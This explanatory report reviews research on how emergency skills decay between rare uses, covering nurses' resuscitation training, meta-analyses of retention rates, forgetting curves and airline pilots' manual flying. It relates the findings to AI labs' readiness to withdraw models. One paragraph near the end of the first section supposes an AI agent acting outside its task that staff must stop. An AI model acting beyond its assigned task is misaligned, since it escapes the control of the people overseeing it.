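# Skill decay between rare emergencies, and what it means for incident response at AI labs

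## Why emergency skills fade and how the loss is measured

Skill decay is the loss of trained skills or knowledge after a period without use. It matters most for people such as nurses, pilots and soldiers, who train for things that rarely happen and must then do them well at short notice. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, first in typing and juggling, then in military tasks, and increasingly in medical ones.

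Nurses on ordinary hospital wards are a typical case. They take a course in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and rescue breaths given to a patient whose heart has stopped, and may then go a year or more without meeting a cardiac arrest. Hopstock (2008), in *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation; use, training and self-confidence in skills*, surveyed 361 staff who worked outside critical care at three Norwegian hospitals. Half of all respondents had worked for seven years or longer. Of the 194 registered nurses, 120 had never taken part in a real resuscitation, and only six had ever used a defibrillator, the device that shocks a heart back into rhythm. These shares are rough because they come from self-reports by people who happened to be attending a course.

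### Why emergencies give so little practice

Many of the nurses had no experience because resuscitation attempts are rare on any one ward. Hopstock cites an earlier count from a large Norwegian university hospital of about 54 attempts a year per 1,000 beds, outside critical care. At that rate, a 30-bed ward would have one or two attempts a year. A full-time nurse, on duty for perhaps a fifth of the hours in a year, would be present at about one every three years. Rates vary between countries. *What the curtains do not shield*, a study of patients who witness resuscitation, gives 1.0 arrest per 1,000 hospital admissions for the United Kingdom and 9.7 for the United States, so an American nurse would probably not wait as long.

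Hospitals also work to make arrests rarer still. Patients often show abnormal signs for some time before the heart stops, so many hospitals now have a rapid response system, in which ward staff call a specialist team as soon as a patient starts to deteriorate. In *Does implementing a rapid response system decrease the number of in-hospital cardiac arrests?*, Te Velde and colleagues (2011) followed a Dutch hospital with two sites. Within two years of the system's start, arrests fell from 2.6 to 0.6 per 1,000 discharged patients at one site but stayed at 1.4 at the other. Staff at the first site had called the team nearly four times as often, which fits the idea that early calls prevent arrests, though a before-and-after comparison of two sites can't prove it. According to *Why don't hospital staff activate the rapid response system (RRS)?*, many studies and a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling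 of studies) found fewer arrests with these systems, while the only randomised trial across several hospitals at first found no benefit, though a later reanalysis of its data did.

When a specialist team prevents a cardiac arrest, the ward staff get one less chance to practise resuscitation. Practice therefore shifts from resuscitation to prevention, and often from ward staff to specialists.

Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must also stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers, and that automation leaves operators with manual skills they rarely or never need. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Advanced Technology Clinical Simulation Manikins* describes an Australian finding that patients had better odds of survival when their paramedics had attended seven or more cardiac arrests in the preceding three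 years than when they had attended six or fewer. The paramedics' years of career experience made no difference. The finding is a correlation, and busy paramedics may differ from others in more than practice, but it suggests that long experience does not make up for a lack of recent cases.

### What it is that fades

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) draws psychologists' two main explanations of decay from older reviews. One is that practice strengthens a memory trace of the correct movement, and the trace weakens without use. The other is that skills learned later interfere with recalling earlier ones. Either would erode the ward nurse's emergency skills, because the nurse spends the year between arrests learning and doing other things.

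How long a skill lasts also depends on how far the original training went. In a standard account of learning, people first follow the rules of a task with effort, then apply them with few errors, and finally do the task more or less automatically. Tatel points out that most trainees never reach the automatic stage. Recruits who repeatedly strip and reassemble a rifle are an exception. The resuscitation courses at the Norwegian hospitals lasted only three or six hours, so the nurse's skills were probably not very secure even when the course ended.

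"Skill" also covers several things that can fade at different rates. The nurse has factual knowledge, such as knowing that compressions must start at once. The nurse also has the procedural skill to carry out a sequence of steps: check the patient, call for help, start compressions, and attach the defibrillator. Pressing to the right depth at a steady rate takes physical control. A person can pass a written test on resuscitation and still attach the defibrillator late, or do every step in order and press too lightly.

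Gawron summarises a 1972 experiment by Sitterley and Berge that shows why memory for procedures and physical control should be considered separately. Subjects steered a simulated spacecraft from launch into orbit and ran emergency procedures after gaps of one to six months. Their steering declined only moderately until about three months had passed, but their performance on the procedures was already much worse after one. Prophet, however, who reviewed the research on flying skills in 1976, concluded that the difference between the two kinds of skill disappears once one allows for how well organised the task is. On that view, people forget a checklist quickly when its steps are arbitrary, and would remember it better if each step suggested the next.

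Tatel uses "procedural" for any learned action with a physical component, including darts, juggling and resuscitation, but not reciting the steps of a procedure aloud. Much emergency work consists of noticing that something is wrong, deciding what to do, and carrying out steps that are physically easy. Figures from the tasks Tatel covers apply to such work only by analogy.

### Measuring the loss

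People's ratings of their own ability are a poor starting point for measuring skill loss. Hopstock asked staff to rate the statement "I know how to perform CPR" from 1 to 7. Those who had trained within the past six months gave an average rating of 4.5, and those who had trained between one and two years earlier gave 4.6. The average was significantly lower, at 4.0, only among those who had trained more than two years earlier. Hopstock did not test anyone's skill, so the survey can't show how far confidence exceeded ability. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether the two are related.

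So researchers test people instead. They train a group, record how well it performs at the end of training, and give it a retention test after a delay. The retention interval is the time between the last practice or use of a skill and the next test or real use. If the researchers let people keep practising after the retention test, they can also observe relearning, the recovery of a decayed skill by practice.

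One of the field's earliest findings was that relearning a skill is usually faster than learning it the first time. Tatel recounts how Swift, in 1906, taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Hill, another early experimenter, returned to typing after 25 years and again after 50, by then over 80. These subjects usually fell short of their old level on the first attempts, but regained it in less time than they had first taken to reach it. According to a 1972 review that Gawron quotes, retraining took less than half as many trials as the original training.

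To compare a study that counts errors with one that counts seconds, researchers convert the loss into an effect size, a difference in performance expressed in standard deviations. (The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around the average.) The usual formula for skill decay is:

effect size = (average at retention test − average at end of training) ÷ pooled standard deviation

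"Pooled" means the divisor combines the spread of scores on the two occasions. A minus sign means a loss when higher scores are better.

For *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) trained 81 American students for five hours on a computer simulation of an oil-rig explosion. The player directs rig workers, helicopters and boats to rescue survivors and shut off valves. Each mission lasts ten minutes and is worth up to 600 points. At the end of training, students playing alone averaged 141 points. After an average gap of 73 days, they averaged 86 on their first solo mission. The pooled standard deviation works out at about 77, so the effect size is (86 − 141) ÷ 77, or roughly −0.7. If scores followed a bell curve, a student who was average at the end of training would now score at about the 24th percentile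 of the group's end-of-training scores.

Effect sizes are a limited guide to readiness. The same loss in points produces a larger effect size in a group whose members perform alike, because the loss is divided by a smaller spread of scores. The result also depends on the method of calculation. When Tatel simulated tests in which people's scores before and after the gap were strongly correlated, three accepted methods gave average effect sizes of −1.07, −1.62 and −2.59. A hospital cannot tell from an effect size whether its nurses have dropped below the level at which patients survive. To know that, it needs a standard of adequate performance and a count of the nurses who still meet it. It can also help to measure how much of the original gain was lost. The students scored only 4 points before training, so their later fall of 55 points erased about 40% of what they had gained.

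### Why the first attempt counts

The students' average score rose from 86 points to 162 by their third solo mission after the ten-week gap, which was higher than at the end of training. The effect size measured at that mission is about +0.25, which would suggest that the gap improved their performance.

Both numbers are correct, but only the first mission measures the skill the students had when they walked in. By the third they had relearned the task. A researcher who averaged the first and third missions would get 124 points and report a loss of 17 instead of 55. The students needed only part of a two-hour session to recover, which is encouraging for anyone planning refresher training but doesn't help people already on a burning rig. A cardiac arrest is even less forgiving, because the rescuer can't repeat the first minute.

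Even a little practice before a test can obscure how much skill was lost. Arthur and colleagues also had the students play in teams of three. After the gap, teams that went straight into a team mission scored 93 points less than at the end of training, while teams whose members had each just played one ten-minute mission alone scored 35 points less. One group had 10 teams and the other 17, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain, but the difference between them was statistically significant.

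Many published studies report only an average over several attempts. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) tested 150 people on four tasks after a month's delay and showed that the choice of measure can bias the estimate of decay, especially when people are relearning the task. Tatel used first-attempt results where available, but warns that the pooled estimates of decay may be too low because many studies did not report them. The same caution applies to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports that found an average loss of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a month.

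People can relearn a skill even during a single attempt if it goes on long enough. Arthur and colleagues suggest this as one reason why complex tasks seem to resist decay, since a fair test of a complex task takes long enough for people to relearn it along the way. Real emergencies can also be long, and a crew that fights a fire for two days will presumably be better at it on the second, though its early mistakes will still have done damage.

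Fast recovery also doesn't prove that the skill was retained. Psychologists call the advantage of relearning over first learning "savings" and have commonly taken it as a sign that a stable memory survived. Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023), in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, report that each can occur without the other. A team that stumbles at the start of a drill and does well by the end has shown that it can be retrained quickly, but its early mistakes show how it would have started a real emergency that morning.

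### Forgetting, outdated procedures and departed staff

When a ward handles a cardiac arrest badly a year after its staff took a CPR course, a nurse may have forgotten the procedure, which is skill decay. But two other causes can look much the same from the outside. The nurse may remember the procedure as taught, but it has since changed; Hopstock's questionnaire had to allow for steps from "previous or present CPR algorithms". Or the colleague who knew what to do may have taken another job.

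Testing people on the procedure as they originally learned it can show whether they have forgotten it or the procedure has changed. A nurse who fails that test has forgotten. A nurse who passes it but fails the current version needs to be taught the new steps, and more practice of the old ones could make matters worse. If nobody on the ward ever learned the procedure, the place to look is staffing and written records.

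David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, tried to measure how much of an organisation's loss comes from departures. They used records of ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, which let them follow individual paramedics. Their model treats a paramedic's experience as a stock that shrinks a little in each period and grows with new cases:

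experience now = λ × experience last period + new cases

If λ is 1, no experience is lost. If λ is 0.9, a paramedic with 100 emergencies' worth of experience who attends none in the next period is left with 90. The model separately measures what a company loses when new staff replace experienced ones. Turnover did twice as much harm as the decay of individual skill, so an ambulance company that spent its whole budget on refreshers would be addressing the smaller problem. λ includes any loss of value in old experience, whether the paramedic has forgotten it or the work has changed, and the equation doesn't distinguish between the two.

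The research on nurses, pilots and soldiers is mostly about forgetting in jobs where procedures change little from year to year. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, launch models often enough to stay in practice at it, but they seldom have to withdraw one quickly or stop an AI agent that is acting outside its task. Their systems also change with each release, so last year's shutdown steps may be out of date even if an engineer remembers them perfectly.

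## How fast unused skills are lost

After 6.5 months without using a physical skill, people have lost about half of what they gained in training, if the test scores accuracy. If it scores speed, the same loss takes 13 months. These estimates come from *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the largest of three meta-analyses. The other two give different figures, and the results in all three vary widely between tasks.

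### Three pooled estimates

In the best-known meta-analysis, published in 1998, Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and McNelly collected 189 data points from 53 articles that reported performance before and after a period without practice. They grouped the results by the length of the gap and averaged the loss in each group. According to Tatel's summary, the average loss ranged from 0.01 standard deviations within a day of training to 1.4 after more than a year. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations would put an average trainee at about the 8th percentile of the trainees' scores at the end of training.

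The groups between those two endpoints don't show a steady decline. In the detailed results, which Tatel also reproduces and which give slightly different figures, the loss was 1.01 after one to seven days, 1.52 in the second week, 0.65 between one and three months, and 1.27 after more than a year. The smaller loss at one to three months presumably doesn't mean that people regained skills without practice. Each group contained different studies of different tasks, so comparing the groups doesn't show how one set of people changed over time. Half of the data points came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of more than a year.

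*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) covered only training that resembles real work. Across 111 effects from 35 manuscripts, the average loss was 0.38, less than half the 1998 average of 0.95. The loss was 0.08 within a day of training and between 0.24 and 0.84 for longer gaps. It had no clear linear relationship to time, though a regression in the same work did link longer gaps to greater loss. Wang had no data on gaps of more than 180 days.

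The 2025 review drew 1,344 effect sizes from its 457 reports. It used meta-regression instead of sorting the gaps into groups. This method fits a line through all the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones, to estimate how much the loss grows with each extra month. Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis, gives the ranges of uncertainty. The loss grew by 0.08 a month for accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.10) and by 0.06 for speed (0.02 to 0.11). Scores that mix speed and accuracy also lost 0.06 a month. The intervals overlap, so these rates don't establish that accuracy fades faster than speed.

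Even this collection has little data on long gaps, which emergency planners most need. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main analysis, 218 were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months. Gap length explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% between speed results. Most of the difference in how much groups forget must therefore come from the task, the training or the way researchers tested people.

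### Why the reviews disagree

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. The 1998 review included mental exercises such as memorising nonsense syllables. Tatel applied the same method to studies from the same period, but only those of physical skills. For accuracy, the loss within the first week was 0.13 instead of 1.01. After more than a year it was 2.51, about twice the original figure, though this rests on seven data points. The fast early loss in the 1998 review seems to come largely from its mental and often artificial tasks. Tatel also searched more databases, so the two sets of studies differ in other ways.

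Wang's review and the 1998 review had only eight articles in common. Wang left out many artificial laboratory tasks and, unlike the 1998 review, did not estimate effect sizes from reported p-values. With so little overlap, and few long gaps without practice in either review, their averages were unlikely to match.

Some errors could affect every estimate. In Tatel's data, 378 of 1,352 effects showed people performing better after the gap than before it, and 122 of those came from gaps of more than a week. Likely causes include relearning during the test, unrecorded practice, and people working faster but making more mistakes. All of these would make decay look smaller than it is. Publication may make it look larger, since the loss in accuracy grew 0.09 a month faster in published studies than in unpublished ones.

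### What 0.08 a month amounts to

Nurses who lose accuracy at the average rate of 0.08 standard deviations a month would lose 0.24 standard deviations in three months, 0.48 in six and 0.96 in twelve.

That calculation leaves something out. Tatel's fitted line does not start at zero, because studies with gaps of only a few days already found some loss. For accuracy it starts at 0.25:

loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months

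The predicted losses are then 0.49, 0.73 and 1.21. A nurse who finished the course at the 90th percentile would score only slightly above the group's end-of-training average a year later.

The starting value also changes the size of the training gain implied by the half-loss time of 6.5 months. At the monthly rate alone, the loss over that period is 0.52 standard deviations. If that were half the gain, training would have raised performance by 1.04. Adding the starting value of 0.25 brings the loss to 0.77 and the implied gain to 1.54. Tatel pooled 560 results on improvement during training and found an average gain of 1.49 for accuracy, which is close to 1.54.

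The average gain in speed was larger, at 1.89, and the line for speed starts at a loss of only 0.14. Because speed and accuracy decline at similar monthly rates, these two differences explain much of the gap between 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. Tatel cautions that studies of speed and studies of accuracy often used different tasks, so the longer half-loss time for speed may partly reflect what people were learning.

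### Two forgetting curves

A constant monthly loss seems to conflict with the oldest result in memory research, that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Around 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised rows of nonsense syllables and recorded how much time he saved when he relearned them. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject, who spent 70 hours on it. Ebbinghaus saved 58% of the original learning time after about 20 minutes, 44% after an hour, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Dros's savings followed a similar course up to the sixth day but were down to 4% after 31 days.

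Two formulas are the usual candidates for such a curve. One is exponential:

R(t) = R₀ × e^(−t/S)

R(t) is what a person retains after time t, R₀ is what they had at the start, and a larger S means slower forgetting. *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* (2025) describes an AI mathematics tutor that starts from this formula to estimate what a student has forgotten. If forgetting is exponential, people lose the same fraction of what remains in each equal period. For example, if they lose half in the first six months, they will have lost three quarters after twelve.

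The other is a power law, given here in the form used in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*:

R(t) = μ × (1 + t)^(−a)

Here μ is the strength of the initial memory and a sets how steeply it falls. Once some time has passed, each doubling of the gap removes the same fraction of what remains, so forgetting keeps slowing down. Murre and Dros fitted a value of 0.13 for a to Ebbinghaus's results. With that value, a person loses about 9% of the remaining memory between one hour and two, and about 9% of what is left between one month and two. The formula also implies that a stronger memory loses more at first in absolute terms, so a better-trained group can drop further in its first weeks and still be ahead.

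A single exponential does not fit Ebbinghaus's data. His savings fell by about a quarter between 20 minutes and an hour. If they had kept falling by the same proportion every 40 minutes, almost nothing would have remained the next day, but he still saved a third of the time. *Predicting Recall Probability to Adaptively Prioritize Study* (2018) uses a power law because earlier research found that it described forgetting better than an exponential. But Murre and Dros found that the sum of two exponentials, one fast and one slow, fitted the data from the four subjects they compared about as well as a power law. *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) uses the choice between an exponential and a power law to test its method for choosing informative experiments, because memory data can be hard to assign to one or the other.

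Different parts of a practical skill may also fade at different rates. Murre and Dros point out that Ebbinghaus's curve averages over syllables he knew well and others he barely knew, which may explain part of its shape. A nurse likewise finishes a course knowing some steps well and others barely. If the barely learned steps are forgotten within weeks and the others last for years, the nurse's total score will drop fast and then level off, whatever formula describes the forgetting of each step. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* cites a 2014 review that found this pattern in clinical skills, which declined over 6 to 18 months out of practice, steeply at first and more gradually later.

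### How a straight line can fit a curve

The table shows the loss, in standard deviations, under three forgetting curves for a group that gained 1.49 standard deviations in training. On all three curves, the group loses about half the gain in 6.5 months. The straight line is the one given above for accuracy. The power law uses the exponent of 0.13 from Ebbinghaus's data but measures time in days, purely for illustration.

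| Time since training | Straight line | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 1 month | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 3 months | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 6 months | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 12 months | 1.21 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| 24 months | 2.17 | 1.37 | 0.86 |

A straight line can't show a steep early drop, so the drop is included in the line's starting value. The 0.25 is best read as a rough allowance for what people lose in the first days, and the 0.08 as the slower loss that follows. The line also combines results from hundreds of studies with different tasks and people. Even if every group's skill declined along a curve, those curves would differ in steepness, and a straight line could still be the best simple summary of all the results.

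Tatel tested both a straight line and curves for skill loss over time. The curves fitted no better than the line for speed and mixed scores. They fitted better for accuracy, but implied that skill improves during some periods of disuse, so Tatel kept the line. The line cannot hold indefinitely, because beyond about 15 months it predicts that people would perform worse than before they were trained.

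The three decay curves differ most at times when people are rarely tested. Under the power law, a group loses more in the first month than in the next eleven. Under the exponential, most of the first year's loss comes after the first three months, so there is less for an early refresher to restore. All three curves nearly coincide at six months, so an organisation that tests its staff only then can't tell which one applies. It would learn much more by testing some people after a month and others after a year.

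### What makes a skill fade faster

Besides time, the reviews examine other features of a task or study that go with faster or slower loss, called moderators, such as how cognitively demanding the task is. In the 1998 review, the average loss was 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. Wang found the greatest loss in tasks with moderate cognitive and minimal physical demands, and the least in physically demanding tasks that needed little thought, where people improved by 0.23 over the gap. The 2025 review left out purely cognitive tasks, so it can't settle whether cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

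In 1998, average losses looked much larger for accuracy (1.02) than for speed (0.33), but the gap has since shrunk to the small difference in monthly rates. The two are hard to separate because someone unsure of a skill can slow down to avoid mistakes. An accuracy test would then show little decay even if the person had become much slower. Tatel found only a weak correlation (0.16) between speed and accuracy results from the same study. Both matter in an emergency, so a drill that records only whether the team got everything right could miss that it took twice as long.

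Skill at complex tasks seems to fade more slowly than skill at simple ones. Wang found a loss of 0.50 for tasks with few distinct steps and 0.26 for tasks with many. Skills used in changing conditions also lasted better than those used in stable ones. Tatel found the same general pattern and suggests that harder tasks demand more attention during training, which helps people remember them. But realism may explain the difference, because the simple tasks were often artificial laboratory ones, and accuracy on these faded faster than on real-world tasks by 0.11 standard deviations a month.

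Studies of particular jobs are less reassuring. *Surgery and technical skill decay* reports that measurable loss in keyhole surgery appeared after 11 weeks at the earliest, among medical students doing moderately difficult and difficult tasks. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that people lose skill at a task faster when it has many steps that they must do in a fixed order and on time. Wang's figures partly support this, with the loss rising from 0.29 to 0.45 as tasks required more coordination and tighter sequencing. Tatel's data suggest the opposite, at least for mixed scores, so "complex" seems too broad a label to predict much about skill loss.

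Researchers long believed that people keep continuous skills, such as steering, better than skills with a fixed sequence and a clear end, such as starting up a power plant. Wang's averages are consistent with this, with losses of 0.30 for continuous tasks and 0.44 for fixed-sequence tasks. The 1998 review found the reverse, possibly because most of its continuous tasks were also cognitive. Tatel found an advantage for continuous tasks in mixed scores but none in accuracy. Continuous tasks also give people more chance to relearn during the test, which could produce an apparent advantage.

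Occasional use is the factor in skill loss that an organisation can most easily change. People who had a few chances to perform a skill during the gap lost accuracy more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, a large difference given that the average loss was 0.08 a month. These chances included earlier tests, so even checking a skill may help to preserve it. Tatel found no clear benefit for speed. The size of the benefit for accuracy is uncertain, because only a tenth of the accuracy results involved occasional use and few of those studies set out to test its effect. The evidence on planned refreshers is a better guide to how much practice people need.

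### Diagnosis and decisions

All the monthly rates come from tasks that required physical action. Tatel excluded tests that people could pass by reciting a procedure or picking the right answer from a list. But many emergencies depend on noticing an unusual reading, working out its cause, and choosing between two bad options. Klostermann and colleagues warn that findings from physical tasks such as life support do not simply transfer to these complex cognitive skills.

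The older reviews included mental tasks and mostly found greater loss in them, but their figures are a poor guide to diagnosis. Remembering a row of meaningless syllables has little in common with tracing a fault, where each clue narrows the search for the next. Diagnosis also draws on several kinds of memory. Klostermann and colleagues cite studies in which people retained factual knowledge well, and they note that operators of automated plants monitor and adjust their systems every day. Routine work could therefore maintain part of a diagnostic skill while the rarely used part fades. It is hard to know in advance which part an emergency will require.

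In one of the accidents they describe, workers at a chemical plant were preparing two pieces of equipment for infrequent maintenance, but closed and isolated only one valve. The control system showed signs of a leak, but no one detected it, and a flash fire left an operator with second-degree burns. It is unknown whether anyone had forgotten their training. Closing a valve takes little physical skill, but the workers needed to know which valves to close and to recognise what the readings meant. A decay rate estimated largely from surgical, sporting and laboratory tasks gives little idea of how long such knowledge lasts.

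## Which flying skills pilots keep and which they lose

A pilot has to steer the aircraft while keeping track of its position, recalling procedures and watching for faults, so researchers can compare physical and mental skills in the same person. Experienced pilots keep basic control of an aircraft well, and have more trouble navigating and diagnosing faults without automation. But their control becomes less precise when they rarely practise it, and newly licensed pilots lose a good deal of both physical and mental skills. The evidence therefore partly supports the common view in aviation that steering lasts for years, while memory for procedures and awareness of the situation fade within months.

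### Four months without flying

Much of the support for this view comes from an experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, published as a US Navy report in 1960 and as a journal article in 1971. They taught two groups to fly by instruments alone, one with five training trials and the other with ten, and tested them again after four months without flying. According to Gawron, people lost more of their procedural skill than of their ability to keep the aircraft on its path, and emergency procedures were among the worst affected. The group with more training did better throughout, including on the first attempt after the gap.

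In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) conclude from the experiment that pilots who learn physical control well at the start need only occasional practice to keep it, but that mental skills need more frequent practice, however well pilots first learn them. These mental skills include recalling the steps of a procedure, remembering which steps are done, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is abnormal.

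The experiment tested retention after only one interval, so it can't show whether pilots lost the mental skills in the first month or the fourth. Steering may also look better preserved than it is, because pilots can correct steering errors during the test. Prophet, who doubted that the two kinds of skill differ fundamentally, also concluded that how much people forget depends mostly on the length of the gap and little on how skilled they were before it. On that view, a better-trained pilot forgets about as much as anyone else but starts from a higher level.

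### New private pilots over two years

Physical control declined much more in a study of beginners. Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983), in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, followed employees of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, who had just earned a private pilot certificate. A check pilot flew with them in a small Cessna and scored 29 tasks, marking details such as airspeed and heading as either within limits or wrong. The researchers had scored the same tasks when the pilots qualified. Of the 42 people who began the study, 21 took the final check.

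Across the 27 tasks analysed, the average error rate rose from 8.9% at certification to 38.1% after 16 months and 42.4% after 24. Averaging the scores for each task gives an error rate of about 28% at eight months, so more than half of the two-year loss occurred in the first eight months. The table shows the percentage of items that pilots performed correctly on some of the tasks.

| Task | At certification | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
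|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine check before take-off | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| Radio communications | 100 | 93 | 87 | 74 |
| Engine failure in flight | 92 | 88 | 67 | 77 |
| Straight and level flight | 72 | 74 | 76 | 66 |
| Landing at an airfield without a control tower | 94 | 68 | 55 | 51 |
| Flying at the lowest controllable speed | 83 | 62 | 37 | 39 |
| Steep turns | 79 | 54 | 51 | 38 |

Pilots' score on steep turns fell by half, even though these are largely a matter of physical control. Straight and level flight, which pilots practise whenever they fly, barely changed. Pilots read the steps of the engine check from a checklist, so they could hardly go wrong as long as they remembered to use it, though as a procedure it might have been expected to fade. Engine failures and forced landings were among the tasks with the smallest losses, so emergency procedures don't always fade first.

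Childs and colleagues concluded that the losses were greatest in tasks that require pilots to think and steer at the same time, such as joining the traffic around an airport and landing. At the last check, every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control, and seven in ten used the wrong procedure to enter a stall exercise. Gawron describes a similar result from 1967 among 176 military pilots. Those who flew only to stay proficient had the most deficiencies in tasks that required processing information quickly while steering.

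Some of the private pilots took about 40 hours of instrument training during the study, which delayed their loss of skill but did not prevent it. Eleven pilots did most of their training before the eight-month check. Their error rate rose by only 5.8 percentage points before the check, then by 21.5 over the next eight months. A group that trained mostly after the check had the opposite pattern, with a rise of 20.3 points followed by one of 8.9. Pilots with no further training got worse by 26.6 points in the first eight months and changed little after that, though only four of them were left by 16 months. The training also seemed to help with tasks it did not include, since the early group made fewer errors than the later group on all nine such tasks at eight months. The researchers did not assign the groups at random, but the reversal makes it unlikely that one group simply had better pilots.

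The pilots had only a rough idea of how much they had lost. Before the eight-month check, they predicted how well they would do, and their predictions correlated at 0.50 with their overall performance. For individual tasks, their ratings correlated with their performance at only 0.36 on average. Written test scores had also fallen by then but did not predict who would fly well. A private pilot who chooses refresher training by personal impression or quiz results could easily practise the wrong things.

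### Airline pilots with less and less automation

Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation, so they can get out of practice at doing it themselves. Casner and colleagues tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. On average, the pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours, including 623 in the past year. Each pilot flew in a simulator beside a second pilot who carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

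To test physical control, the researchers took away automation in stages. At first the autopilot followed a route stored in the flight management computer. Then the pilots steered by hand with a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Finally they steered using only the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale.

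The pilots did most of this well. They missed 2% of assigned courses, 10% of altitudes and 15% of speeds when flying an arrival on raw data. Even with the autopilot on, they missed 8% of speeds. They did worst on the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. There they missed 38% of assigned speeds on raw data and 6% with the flight director.

All 16 pilots said they had practised raw-data flying thoroughly in their early training, but only two still did so at least sometimes. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Recent practice made no significant difference to errors during the arrival or the approach, but with only two pilots still practising on raw data, the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect.

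The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground, without the flight management computer. All had learned the method, but none still practised it. They remembered how to operate the equipment, and 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. But they had difficulty keeping track of the flight and of when to take each step. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of these errors. Recall of a procedure and awareness of the situation therefore don't necessarily fade together.

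The researchers also made instruments fail without warning, and disabled the system that would normally have alerted the crew.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
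| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many kept following the bad instrument. During the airspeed fault, 14 of the 16 correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half of them set off the warning at least four times. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would leave pilots poorly prepared for an unexpected one.

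About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 12% when they steered with the flight director and 7% when they steered on raw data. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a companion study from the same sessions, which found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered in the quiet periods that automation was meant to free for planning. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76), but did not make significantly more steering errors.

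Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their mental skills in use by following what the automation is doing, and that these skills fade when pilots stop paying attention. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would also appear if pilots who were less capable to begin with were more easily distracted. The estimates are also imprecise because the study had only 16 pilots. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with navigation errors runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

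Nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks when they were in full practice, so the experiment is good evidence of which skills were weak but weaker evidence of how much each had declined. Navigating by beacon may always have produced more errors than holding an altitude. The contrast between control and thinking is also less clear than the study's conclusion suggests, since pilots missed speeds on raw-data missed approaches as often as they flew the wrong heading in the navigation test (38% in both cases).

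### Precise control needs recent practice

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice mattered more to manual flying skill than total flying hours or the time since flight school. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand on raw data, following the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. The pilots were captains and first officers (co-pilots) from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the beams, and fleet predicted performance better than any other factor.

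*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. Near the end of a simulated night flight, the researchers made the autopilot fail, and the pilots had to land by hand. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence test. The captains' typical deviation from the radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway was more than twice that of the first officers.

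The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of practice. The 2016 study could separate the effects of rank and fleet because it included long-haul first officers and short-haul captains. It still compared different pilots at one time and did not track any pilot's skills as they declined.

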